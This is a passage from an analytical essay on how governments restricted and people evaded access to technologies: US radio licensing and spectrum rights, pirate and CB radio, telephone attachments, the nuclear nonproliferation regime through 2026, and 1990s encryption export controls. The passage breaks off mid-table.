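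This damage comes from having too many transmitters on the air at once, so any remedy has to limit who transmits, on what frequency, when, and at what power. American broadcasters used the frequencies from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, which made 96 channels spaced 10 kilocycles apart. The United States left six of these to Canada. According to the Federal Radio Commission's *Second Annual Report* (1928), 698 stations held licences to use the other 90 in July 1927.

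### From the 1912 act to General Order 40

The Radio Act of August 13, 1912 made it a crime to transmit across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. Offenders could be fined up to $500 and lose their equipment. According to the Federal Judicial Center, Congress wrote the act with radio telegraphy in mind and gave the secretary too little power to turn down unworthy applicants. After the First World War, the Navy asked for a government monopoly on radio, but Congress did not approve it.

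Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, tried to ration licences. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), the D.C. Circuit ordered him to license a telegraph company he had refused, but let him choose its wavelength and hours. Hoover continued to ration licences, and when the channels filled up, newcomers had to buy an existing station. The *Chicago Tribune* bought one in 1924 for $50,000. The Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free licence and learned in January 1926 that every frequency was taken.

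Zenith, a Chicago radio manufacturer, was licensed to broadcast for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 it began broadcasting at other times on a wavelength of 329.5 metres (about 910 kilocycles), one of the channels left to Canada. The government prosecuted and lost in April 1926. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), Judge Wilkerson of the federal district court in northern Illinois found that Congress had given the secretary no standard for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric, and no power to add regulations of his own.

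Hoover asked the acting attorney general, William Donovan, for an opinion instead of appealing. Donovan concluded on July 8 that the secretary had to license every applicant and could not assign frequencies, hours or power. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) quotes a magazine's report that by December about 75 new stations had come on the air and about as many had switched wavelengths. When the Federal Radio Commission started work the next spring, it found 41 American stations using Canada's six channels or frequencies close enough to disrupt them.

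Congress had created the commission in the Radio Act of February 23, 1927. Its five members could grant or refuse a licence according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase vague enough to allow nearly any decision. The courts had ruled that Hoover did not have this discretion.

Evasion helped bring about a stronger law, but Hoover had already wanted one for years. He recalled in his memoirs that members of Congress kept asking why they should bother when his voluntary system was working so well. The system stopped working after the Zenith decision, and Congress passed a law within a year.

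In March 1928, the Davis Amendment required the commission to divide licences, channels and transmitting power equally among five regions of the country. The commission then told 164 stations that it doubted they were serving the public and asked them to prove otherwise. Sixty-two lost their licences, about half by default.

General Order 40 followed on August 30. It set aside 40 of the 90 channels for powerful stations, free of interference at night, so that people in remote areas could get clear reception. A companion order let these stations use 25,000 watts, and up to 50,000 as an experiment. On most of the remaining channels, stations shared a frequency and could use no more than 1,000 watts.

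The commission's allocation of channels plainly favoured large stations, but it is less clear whether the commission meant to favour the big networks. Radio Broadcast, a magazine of the time, noted that three of New York State's four cleared channels went to the networks' key stations. The commission denied favouritism and pointed out that many stations had joined a network only after they got a good channel. Listeners would have heard network programmes either way. But the commission gave powerful stations fewer cleared channels than the 50 recommended by the engineers it consulted. Stricter technical rules may also have hurt small stations by requiring them to buy expensive equipment, which is one possible reason so many nonprofit stations disappeared.

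The 62 deletions removed about 9% of American stations, so the number of independent broadcasters fell only modestly. Those on the best channels gained a great deal of reach.

### Did radio need licences?

In 1943, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the Supreme Court that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, and that radio needed regulation as much as cars needed traffic control. The economist Ronald Coase replied in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that almost everything in an economy is scarce. In a passage that Essential Scholars (2023) reproduces, he imagines a field where one person plants a crop, a second builds a house on top of it, and a third knocks down the house to park cars. The result would be chaos, but only because nobody owned the field. Coase wanted the government to define rights to frequencies, sell them, and let the courts deal with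 trespassers.

Coase assumed that Congress had made an honest mistake, but Hazlett argues that it understood what it was doing. Broadcasters had been buying and selling stations along with their frequencies for several years, and Hoover's officials had explained this market to senators.

In the autumn of 1926, an Illinois judge recognized something like a property right in a frequency. WGN, the *Tribune*'s station, complained that a rival had moved too close to it on the dial, and the judge ordered the rival to stay at least 50 kilocycles away. That December, Congress passed a resolution denying that anyone could own a wavelength. Hazlett concludes that the 1927 act was a bargain in which established broadcasters got protection from newcomers and politicians got influence over broadcasters. His account is close to Stigler's theory of regulation, except that politicians share the gains.

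The main reply comes from Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*. They agree that many lawmakers understood the property-rights option, but think Congress rejected it because it feared that a few companies would buy up the airwaves and control public opinion. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, competitors could start new ones, but nobody could start another radio station once the frequencies were taken. The 1927 act penalized illegal monopolies in radio and banned common ownership of radio and wire systems, a measure aimed at the telephone company AT&T. It also stopped foreigners from holding more than a fifth of the voting stock in a licensed company. As Moss and Fein point out, that rule reduced the number of possible buyers for a station, so it is hard to explain as a favour to station owners.

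Hazlett's argument is more convincing than Coase's, since lawmakers are unlikely to have overlooked a market that officials had just described to them. He is less convincing about motives. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum in the 1934 Communications Act* (Hazlett 2014) treats Congress's re-enactment of the whole 1927 act in 1934 as evidence that lawmakers wanted the results it had produced. But lawmakers who feared a single radio trust might have been satisfied with a few competing networks. Moss and Fein rely heavily on speeches, in which politicians rarely discuss their own self-interest.

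None of these writers defends open access to every frequency. The private owners Coase proposed would have shut out roughly as many would-be broadcasters as the commission did. The writers disagree about who should decide who gets to broadcast. Congress accepted an official body with wide discretion partly because it feared private concentration, which complicates the drift argument, in which official discretion is the danger.

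The United States eventually tried Coase's method for other uses of radio. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) reports that the government held its first licence auction, for paging services, on July 25, 1994, and had sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion by the end of 2008. An auction still limits the number of users, but officials no longer choose them. Because the licences go to whoever can pay most, auctions may do little to limit the power of large companies.

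### Pirates, truckers and Wi-Fi

The BBC had held a legal monopoly on radio broadcasting in Britain since the 1920s, and in the early 1960s it played little pop music. In March 1964, Radio Caroline started broadcasting pop from a ship off the east coast of England, just outside territorial waters, where British licensing law did not apply. Other stations soon followed, on ships and on abandoned wartime sea forts.

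The government first responded by tightening control. The Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967, which took effect that August, made it a crime for British people to work for an offshore station, supply it or advertise on it. These restrictions were well chosen because the stations relied on the shore for food, fuel and money. Nearly all of them closed at once. Caroline continued until the following March and returned in the 1970s.

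But the government also gave the pirates' listeners much of what they wanted. The BBC launched Radio 1, a pop station, on September 30, 1967, and hired several of the pirates' presenters. Parliament passed the Sound Broadcasting Act in 1972, and the first legal commercial station on the British mainland opened in London in October 1973. This ended the BBC's monopoly, though the new stations still needed a licence.

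The offshore pirate stations were only part of the reason Britain introduced commercial radio. The country had had commercial television since 1955, and the Conservatives, who won the 1970 election, favoured commercial radio and might have introduced it anyway. But the pirates' millions of listeners would have made it harder to argue that the BBC met the public's needs.

Citizens' band radio, or CB, is a clearer example of users weakening a rule by ignoring it. CB is a short-range two-way service, and the US government opened its best-known frequencies in 1958. Users needed a licence and had to identify themselves on the air with an official call sign. After the oil crisis of 1973 and the national 55 mph speed limit, truck drivers used CB to find fuel and warn each other about police, and millions of other people bought sets. Many users never applied for a licence and used nicknames instead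 of call signs.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had replaced the radio commission in 1934, could not realistically prosecute everyone who broke the rules on citizens band (CB) radio. In 1982 Congress authorized it to stop issuing individual CB licences, and it did so in 1983. Anyone in the United States could then use CB, but limits on channels and power remained, and manufacturers could sell only approved sets. The FCC had already banned the sale of amplifiers made for the band. Its main control had moved from millions of users to a much smaller number of manufacturers.

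The drawback was that CB channels were often crowded and noisy, and some people still used illegal amplifiers. The government could tolerate this because a bad CB channel mostly bothered other CB users. It would have been less tolerant of similar problems on the frequencies that pilots use.

Britain took longer to reach a similar result. CB radio was illegal there, but by the end of the 1970s so many people were using imported sets that the government legalized a version of it in 1981, but required users to have a licence. It dropped that requirement in 2006.

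People can now use some radio frequencies without an individual licence. The FCC had allowed very weak unlicensed transmitters since 1938. In 1985 it opened three bands to unlicensed devices of up to one watt if they used spread spectrum, a technique that spreads a signal thinly over many frequencies so that it is less likely to interfere with other signals on any one of them. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth developed in one of these bands, where microwave ovens already caused a lot of interference.

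The power limit prevents much of the interference that licensing would otherwise have to prevent. In open space, a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the signal from a one-watt transmitter is as strong at 100 metres as the signal from a 50,000-watt transmitter at about 22 kilometres. Neighbours can therefore use the same frequency without a commission to decide between them. This change came from better technology and a regulator that wanted fewer rules, and had almost nothing to do with evasion.

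### The telephone and its attachments

For much of the 20th century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone system. It rented telephones to its customers and forbade them to attach anything it had not supplied. AT&T argued that a badly made device could injure repair workers or disrupt other people's calls, and that no company could be responsible for a network if outsiders controlled part of it. AT&T also made the equipment and collected the rent, so it was both the Baptist and the bootlegger in Yandle's terms, because it profited from a restriction it defended on safety grounds.

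The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. It had no electrical connection to the network, but AT&T banned it, and the FCC upheld the ban in 1955. A federal appeals court overturned the FCC's decision in *Hush-A-Phone Corp. v. United States* (1956). The court noted that a caller could get much the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and held that customers could use their telephones in any reasonable way that benefited them without harming the public.

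AT&T read the ruling narrowly and went on banning most other devices. One was the Carterfone, which connected a two-way radio to the telephone system so that someone in a remote place, such as an oil field, could talk to a caller in town. An operator put an ordinary handset into a cradle, which relayed the conversation without wiring the two systems together. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sold about 3,500 before the FCC ruled in June 1968. The commission found the device harmless and struck down the ban, but said telephone companies could still keep out devices that caused harm.

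AT&T then allowed customers to connect their own equipment, but usually only through a protective device they had to rent from the telephone company. This kept the company in charge of the connection and made competing equipment more expensive. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 1970 that the danger to the network was real, but that standards and certification could deal with it as well as AT&T's devices could.

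The FCC adopted a registration programme for telephone equipment in 1975, and the programme survived a court challenge in 1977. Manufacturers had their designs tested against published limits and registered them. Customers could then plug the equipment into a standard jack and no longer needed AT&T's permission or its protective device. The FCC could refuse a design that failed the tests, but it had no reason to consider whether another brand of telephone was needed.

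This worked because the possible harms were few and measurable. The Academy's panel had identified four: dangerous voltages, signals strong enough to leak into other calls, electrically unbalanced lines that caused noise, and faulty control signals that could misdirect or misbill a call. All four reach the network through the same pair of wires, so an engineer can test for them at the plug without knowing who will use the device or why. One test also covers every copy of a design, provided the factory builds them all alike. If a faulty telephone reaches the network, it may spoil some calls until the company disconnects it, but the damage is limited and reversible. Such a standard would be much less useful for a technology whose danger depends on the user's intent.

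Customers went on to connect answering machines, fax machines and modems, and the network kept working. AT&T was right that the network needed protection, but wrong that only AT&T could provide it. The company still controlled the network itself until 1984, when an antitrust settlement broke the company up.

### How radio and the telephone answer the six questions

The authorities restricted radio transmitters and telephone attachments by controlling frequencies, the boats that supplied offshore stations, factories and telephone lines. People got around these controls by switching wavelengths, broadcasting from ships anchored offshore, ignoring the licence rules and selling forbidden devices.

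In each case, exclusive control existed before anyone evaded it. American radio licensing began before broadcasting did, the BBC's monopoly was about 40 years old when Radio Caroline appeared, and AT&T was banning attachments long before the Carterfone.

After the leaks in American broadcasting and British radio, officials asked for wider powers and got them, in 1927 and 1967 respectively. The British law nearly restored the BBC's monopoly for about six years. With CB and telephone equipment, regulators gave up deciding who could take part and regulated the equipment instead. In three of the four cases, more people ended up with access than before. Evasion was a major cause of this for CB and a partial one for British radio. In telephony, evasion mattered mainly because sellers of forbidden devices were willing to fight for them before the FCC and in court.

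American broadcasting is the exception, and it does support the drift argument. Zenith's defiance showed that the existing law was weak, and Congress replaced it with one that gave officials the discretion they had wanted for years. Officials used that discretion to take stations off the air and give the best channels to large stations. But more than 600 stations kept their licences, and Congress never created the government monopoly that the Navy had asked for.

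## Nuclear weapons and the nonproliferation regime

The US government got a monopoly on atomic energy in August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, when no other country had a nuclear bomb. The US Navy never got its monopoly on radio. The demand for a monopoly on atomic energy came first, whereas under the drift argument monopoly should come last, after a series of leaks. Congress gave up much of the atomic monopoly in 1954.

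### The monopoly of 1946

Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a five-member Atomic Energy Commission owned all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the United States, along with every plant that could make enough for a bomb. Information about producing these materials or using them for weapons or power was secret unless the commission cleared it, no matter who had discovered it. Anyone who passed it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The government could not share even industrial know-how with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

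The Act also required the commission to refuse or restrict any licence that might help a private company build a monopoly. As with radio in 1927, Congress seems to have feared concentrated power in private hands more than in the government's.

A leak did affect the Act's section on information. In February 1946, Americans learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic secrets. Conservatives in Congress then toughened the bill, according to the Wikipedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, and the section "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". But the bill already included government ownership when the news broke.

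That June, the financier Bernard Baruch, representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed a worldwide monopoly held by an international authority. Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, control the world's uranium, license all other atomic work, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Baruch built on a report that Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had produced for the State Department in March. He added automatic punishment for violations, which the Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes as going much further than the report had recommended. Under the plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself.

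Baruch had a practical reason to prefer ownership to inspection. If countries may run their own enrichment plants, inspectors have to work out what each plant is for, but if only an international authority may run them, finding any other plant is enough to establish a violation. This is a serious argument for monopoly even if no country has cheated yet.

The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the international control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first and, as Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions. The introduction to a set of Soviet documents, the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, suggests that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted that an agreement was possible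 or even desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The UN's atomic commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never carried out.

### How the monopoly loosened

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of an American design that spies had supplied, on August 29, 1949. Britain, an American ally, tested one in October 1952. British scientists had helped build the American bomb before the 1946 Act, which was meant to keep the bomb away from enemies, cut them off. The Wikipedia article links that exclusion to Britain's decision to make its own.

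The Americans first responded with more and bigger weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. However, they loosened control of civilian technology. In December 1953, President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the knowledge several countries now had would eventually reach others, possibly all of them. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in electricity, medicine and farming, an idea that became known as Atoms for Peace.

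The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* followed, with provisions for licensing reactor operators and cooperating with other nations. It let private companies own reactors, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons, but it never became the uranium bank Eisenhower had described.

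The Soviet bomb was only one cause of this change. American companies wanted to sell reactors, Britain and the Soviet Union were building power stations, and Eisenhower wanted a propaganda success. But the leaks had made secrecy less useful, and the U.S. government responded by giving some of it up without loosening its control of weapons.

Trager mentions critics who think that sharing peaceful nuclear technology led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Some of them may have sought the help because they already wanted a bomb, so the effect could be smaller than it looks.

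### The treaty and the chokepoint

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament, and all members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

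The treaty's inspections concentrate on the chokepoint, enriched uranium and plutonium. More than a dozen countries have mined uranium, but most of them lack a way to enrich it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input comparable to enriched uranium and plutonium, but its description of them as finite and geographically concentrated raw materials isn't quite right.

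Only about one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment removes the unwanted atoms, usually in fast-spinning centrifuges:

| Use | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-238 atoms left for each atom of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | 139 |
| Typical power station fuel | 4% | 24 |
| Some research reactors | 20% | 4 |
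| Weapons | about 90% | about 0.1 |

A plant that makes fuel for power stations has removed 115 of the 139 unwanted atoms, or 83%. The early stages of enrichment also take most of the effort, though the imbalance is smaller. A country with a legal fuel plant has therefore done most of the work of making bomb material. Plutonium poses a similar problem, because it forms in any ordinary uranium reactor and a chemical plant can separate it from the used fuel.

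Since the treaty allows members to run such plants, it relies on safeguards, which work like a financial audit. A government declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors compare its records with their own measurements. They also seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough to make a bomb. It tries to detect the loss of that much in time for other governments to act.

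Inspectors cannot stop violations. They report to the agency's 35-nation board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognized nuclear states has the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

### India, Iraq and the Khan network

On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use both for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common export rules, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under its guidelines, published in 1978, members were to attach safeguards to a list of nuclear exports and use restraint in selling enrichment and plutonium-separation technology.

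The US Congress went further that year and made most American nuclear exports conditional on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. The amended *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* still contains the sections on export licences and criteria. Under American pressure, France dropped plans to sell plutonium-separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan, but West Germany went ahead with a large sale of nuclear technology to Brazil.

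India's 1974 nuclear test led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules made some technology harder to buy. But the group has since grown from seven governments to 48 and decides by consensus, so more governments now have a say. Members can also make exceptions for countries they favor. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, they exempted India from the requirement to accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities.

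Inspections in Iraq had a different weakness, which was that the IAEA checked only what Iraq chose to declare. Inspectors regularly visited its declared sites during the 1980s and found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which requires participating countries to declare much more, including their uranium mines and the workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit at short notice and take dust samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared enrichment. The protocol greatly extended surveillance in direct response to evasion, as the drift argument predicts. But it was voluntary and took no technology away from anyone. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, while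 Brazil and Argentina have refused to sign. Iran applied it for a few years at a time and stopped in 2021.

The third leak was a commercial network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and helped Pakistan build its bomb. He then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through middlemen and workshops in several countries. In October 2003, officials seized a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya, and Khan confessed on television the following February.

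Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, required every country to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other private groups, and to control exports of related materials. It bound even countries that had never joined the NPT. The fifteen governments on the Council had in effect written a law for the whole world, which concentrated rule-making power in their hands. But each country enforces the resolution on its own territory.

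In a speech on February 11, 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuse to sell enrichment and plutonium-separation equipment to any country that did not already have full-scale, working plants. This would have permanently divided the NPT's non-nuclear members into those that could make their own fuel and those that could not. Canada and Brazil were among the countries that objected. The richest industrial countries observed a temporary freeze on new sales, but in 2011 the Suppliers Group instead adopted a list of conditions for buyers, such as good standing under the NPT. A country that meets the conditions can still apply. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium today without having nuclear weapons.

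The authorities tightened control after each of these leaks, but the most exclusive proposals failed. The Bush plan needed the consent of every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and some members wanted to keep the option of enriching uranium. The Baruch Plan had similarly failed because it needed Soviet consent. The 1968 treaty was the great success in restricting access, and it won broad support partly because it offered something to the countries it excluded.

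### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. Today there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world with 30 or 40 nuclear states.

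Such forecasts are a weak baseline. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and many countries that could have built a bomb had good reasons not to, such as the cost or an alliance with the United States. The timing doesn't show that the treaty deserves all the credit either. Five countries got the bomb in the 20 years up to 1964. Another four (Israel, India, South Africa and Pakistan) got it or tested a device in roughly the next 25 years, even though the treaty took effect early in that period. Only North Korea has done so since. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

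But none of the four was a party to the treaty when it got the bomb. North Korea violated the treaty while it was a member and announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. So no country has tested a nuclear weapon while bound by a promise not to have one. This could mean that the promise works, or that countries that want a bomb don't make that promise.

In a 2016 article, Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these explanations by comparing countries that had seemed similarly likely to join the treaty. They found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the treaty has some effect of its own, though a statistical comparison cannot fully account for what governments secretly wanted.

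Other research gives more weight to American pressure. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of US sanctions had deterred countries that depended on the United States, and that studies of sanctions had missed this because the deterred countries never started a programme. South Korea and Taiwan did start weapons work, but stopped after American threats. The effects of the treaty and American pressure are hard to separate, since the treaty gives the United States a legal reason to object and inspectors give it evidence. Together they probably explain much of why fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than Kennedy feared, though nobody can say how many nuclear states either one prevented.

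### Bombing as enforcement

Governments have also used military force to prevent proliferation. In 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA safeguards, and in 2007 it destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, partly on the claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but found that it had not.

The 1981 attack may have made matters worse. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had no firm plan to build a weapon before the attack, and that its leaders afterwards put far more money and people into a secret programme. Inspectors discovered that programme in 1991.

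In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. On June 12, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

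The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but it also ended outside knowledge of the uranium Iran had already enriched. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites and that its highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. The IAEA last estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60% enrichment, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which by the IAEA's standard is enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

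A second war, which began on February 28, 2026, also hit nuclear sites. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued in November that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran broke its safeguards obligations before the attacks, but a government at war would understandably hesitate to show inspectors where its remaining uranium is.

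### The treaty under strain

The wars also damaged diplomacy over the treaty. Members meet every five years to review it, and the conference that ended on May 22, 2026, was the third in a row to fail. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

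The five recognized nuclear states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, even though New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. Many other governments will conclude, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) puts it, that the five care about the Nonproliferation Treaty only as a way to stop others from getting the bomb.

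Iran could become the second country to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows members to withdraw with three months' notice. In November, the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided to leave, according to *Fars* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta.

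Some American allies have also become more interested in nuclear weapons. Polls have found for years that around 70% of South Koreans want their country to have them. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should look at options related to nuclear weapons. A Defence Institute paper on the failed conference lists the declining credibility of security assurances among the pressures on the treaty. Polls and speeches do not amount to a weapons programme, but both countries rely on American promises of protection. The allies' restraint has depended heavily on those promises, and stricter inspections would do little to replace them.

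### A stable order or an unequal one

Some people see the nuclear regime as a stable intermediate equilibrium, a lasting arrangement in which control is partial and some leakage is tolerated. The number of nuclear states has grown by five since 1963. Other governments objected to the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean bombs and imposed sanctions, but eventually came to tolerate them. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and no world authority owns the uranium.

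Others see a two-class system in which the nuclear states protect their privileged position. AI Frontiers calls the regime an "export cartel", and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued similarly in 2015 that the treaty is a form of collusion among the most powerful states. The five promised to pursue disarmament more than half a century ago and still have their weapons. Enforcement also depends on who breaks the rules. India got an exemption, Israel's undeclared arsenal attracts little pressure from Washington, North Korea got sanctions, and Iraq and Iran were bombed. The United States and Israel, which bombed Iran, both have nuclear weapons, and Israel never joined the treaty.

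Both descriptions are accurate. The first is about how many countries have the bomb, and the second is about who makes and enforces the rules. Neither gives much support to the idea of a structural drift toward monopoly. The treaty's two classes of countries date from 1968, when it wrote an existing division into law, and the number of countries with the bomb has grown from one to nine since 1946. The critics are right that the later leaks led to more inspections and stricter export rules. The wars also fit their argument, since Iran's breaches helped bring on the attacks, though the rivalry between Iran and its attackers was about much more than Iran's nuclear program.

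The equilibrium has also had a technical advantage, because the NPT is meant to deny countries a fixed capability, a first bomb, and building one still takes a government-sized effort after 80 years. Toner's thought experiment, in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, has not come true. Centrifuges were a step toward making bombs easier to build, because they need much less space and electricity than the enrichment plants of the 1940s and are easier to hide. They made Khan's business possible, and Bush's proposal to limit enrichment came within days of Khan's confession.

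## Export controls on encryption

Until 1996, the United States controlled exports of most encryption products under the same rules as tanks and missiles. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is harder to control than nuclear weapons, which require uranium or plutonium that inspectors can weigh, because it needs only a computer and instructions that anyone can copy.

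### The munitions list and the 40-bit limit

For most of the 20th century, the main users of strong encryption were soldiers, diplomats and spies. Breaking German and Japanese codes had helped the Allies win the Second World War, and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to keep reading other countries' messages. The State Department therefore put encryption on the US Munitions List. Companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and the NSA advised on their applications. Americans could use whatever encryption they liked within the United States.

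By the 1990s, banks and software companies needed encryption too. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council report requested by Congress, describes a growing conflict between intelligence gathering and the security needs of American businesses. In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Mass-market software with stronger encryption usually needed an individual licence, which the government rarely granted.

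A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys and the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key, the length used in the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many. If computing power doubles every 18 months, 16 doublings take 24 years. A 56-bit key would then be as easy to break as a 40-bit key was at the start.

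Toner objects to fixed-capability targets because the forbidden capability gets cheaper every year. Strong encryption, by contrast, was easy to run from the beginning, since a computer does hardly any more work to use a 128-bit key than a 40-bit one. But the weak encryption that the rules allowed became easier to break every year, because criminals and foreign spies could buy faster computers as easily as the NSA could.

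### PGP, printed code and broken keys

In January 1991, a Senate anti-terrorism bill included a statement that communications companies should ensure the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law allowed it. The statement would not have been legally binding, and Congress never passed it. But it alarmed Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, and helped prompt him to release a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, that June. Other people put PGP on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries.

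Federal investigators spent about three years looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then, people all over the world were using PGP.

Printed books were another way around the rules. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer named Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook that contained the source code of several ciphers, but not a floppy disk with the same code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book the next year. In 1997 the company that then owned PGP printed the code of a new version and legally shipped the books to Europe, where volunteers scanned more than 6,000 pages to rebuild the program.

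Foreign companies could write their own encryption software. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. Such counts make the controls look less effective than they were, because customers also need to trust a product and fit it into their existing systems. The National Research Council similarly warned that ending export controls would not by itself guarantee American firms a market abroad.

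The controls affected ordinary users more than determined evaders, because most people used whatever encryption came with their software. Netscape's web browser, for example, had an American version with 128-bit encryption and an international one with 40-bit. Many Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to download.

The weak version did not stay safe for long. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to break a message encrypted with it, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. That June, thousands of volunteers pooling their computers found a 56-bit DES key, less than five months after a security company offered a prize for it.

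In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and had tried about a quarter of them when it succeeded. At that speed, trying every key would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
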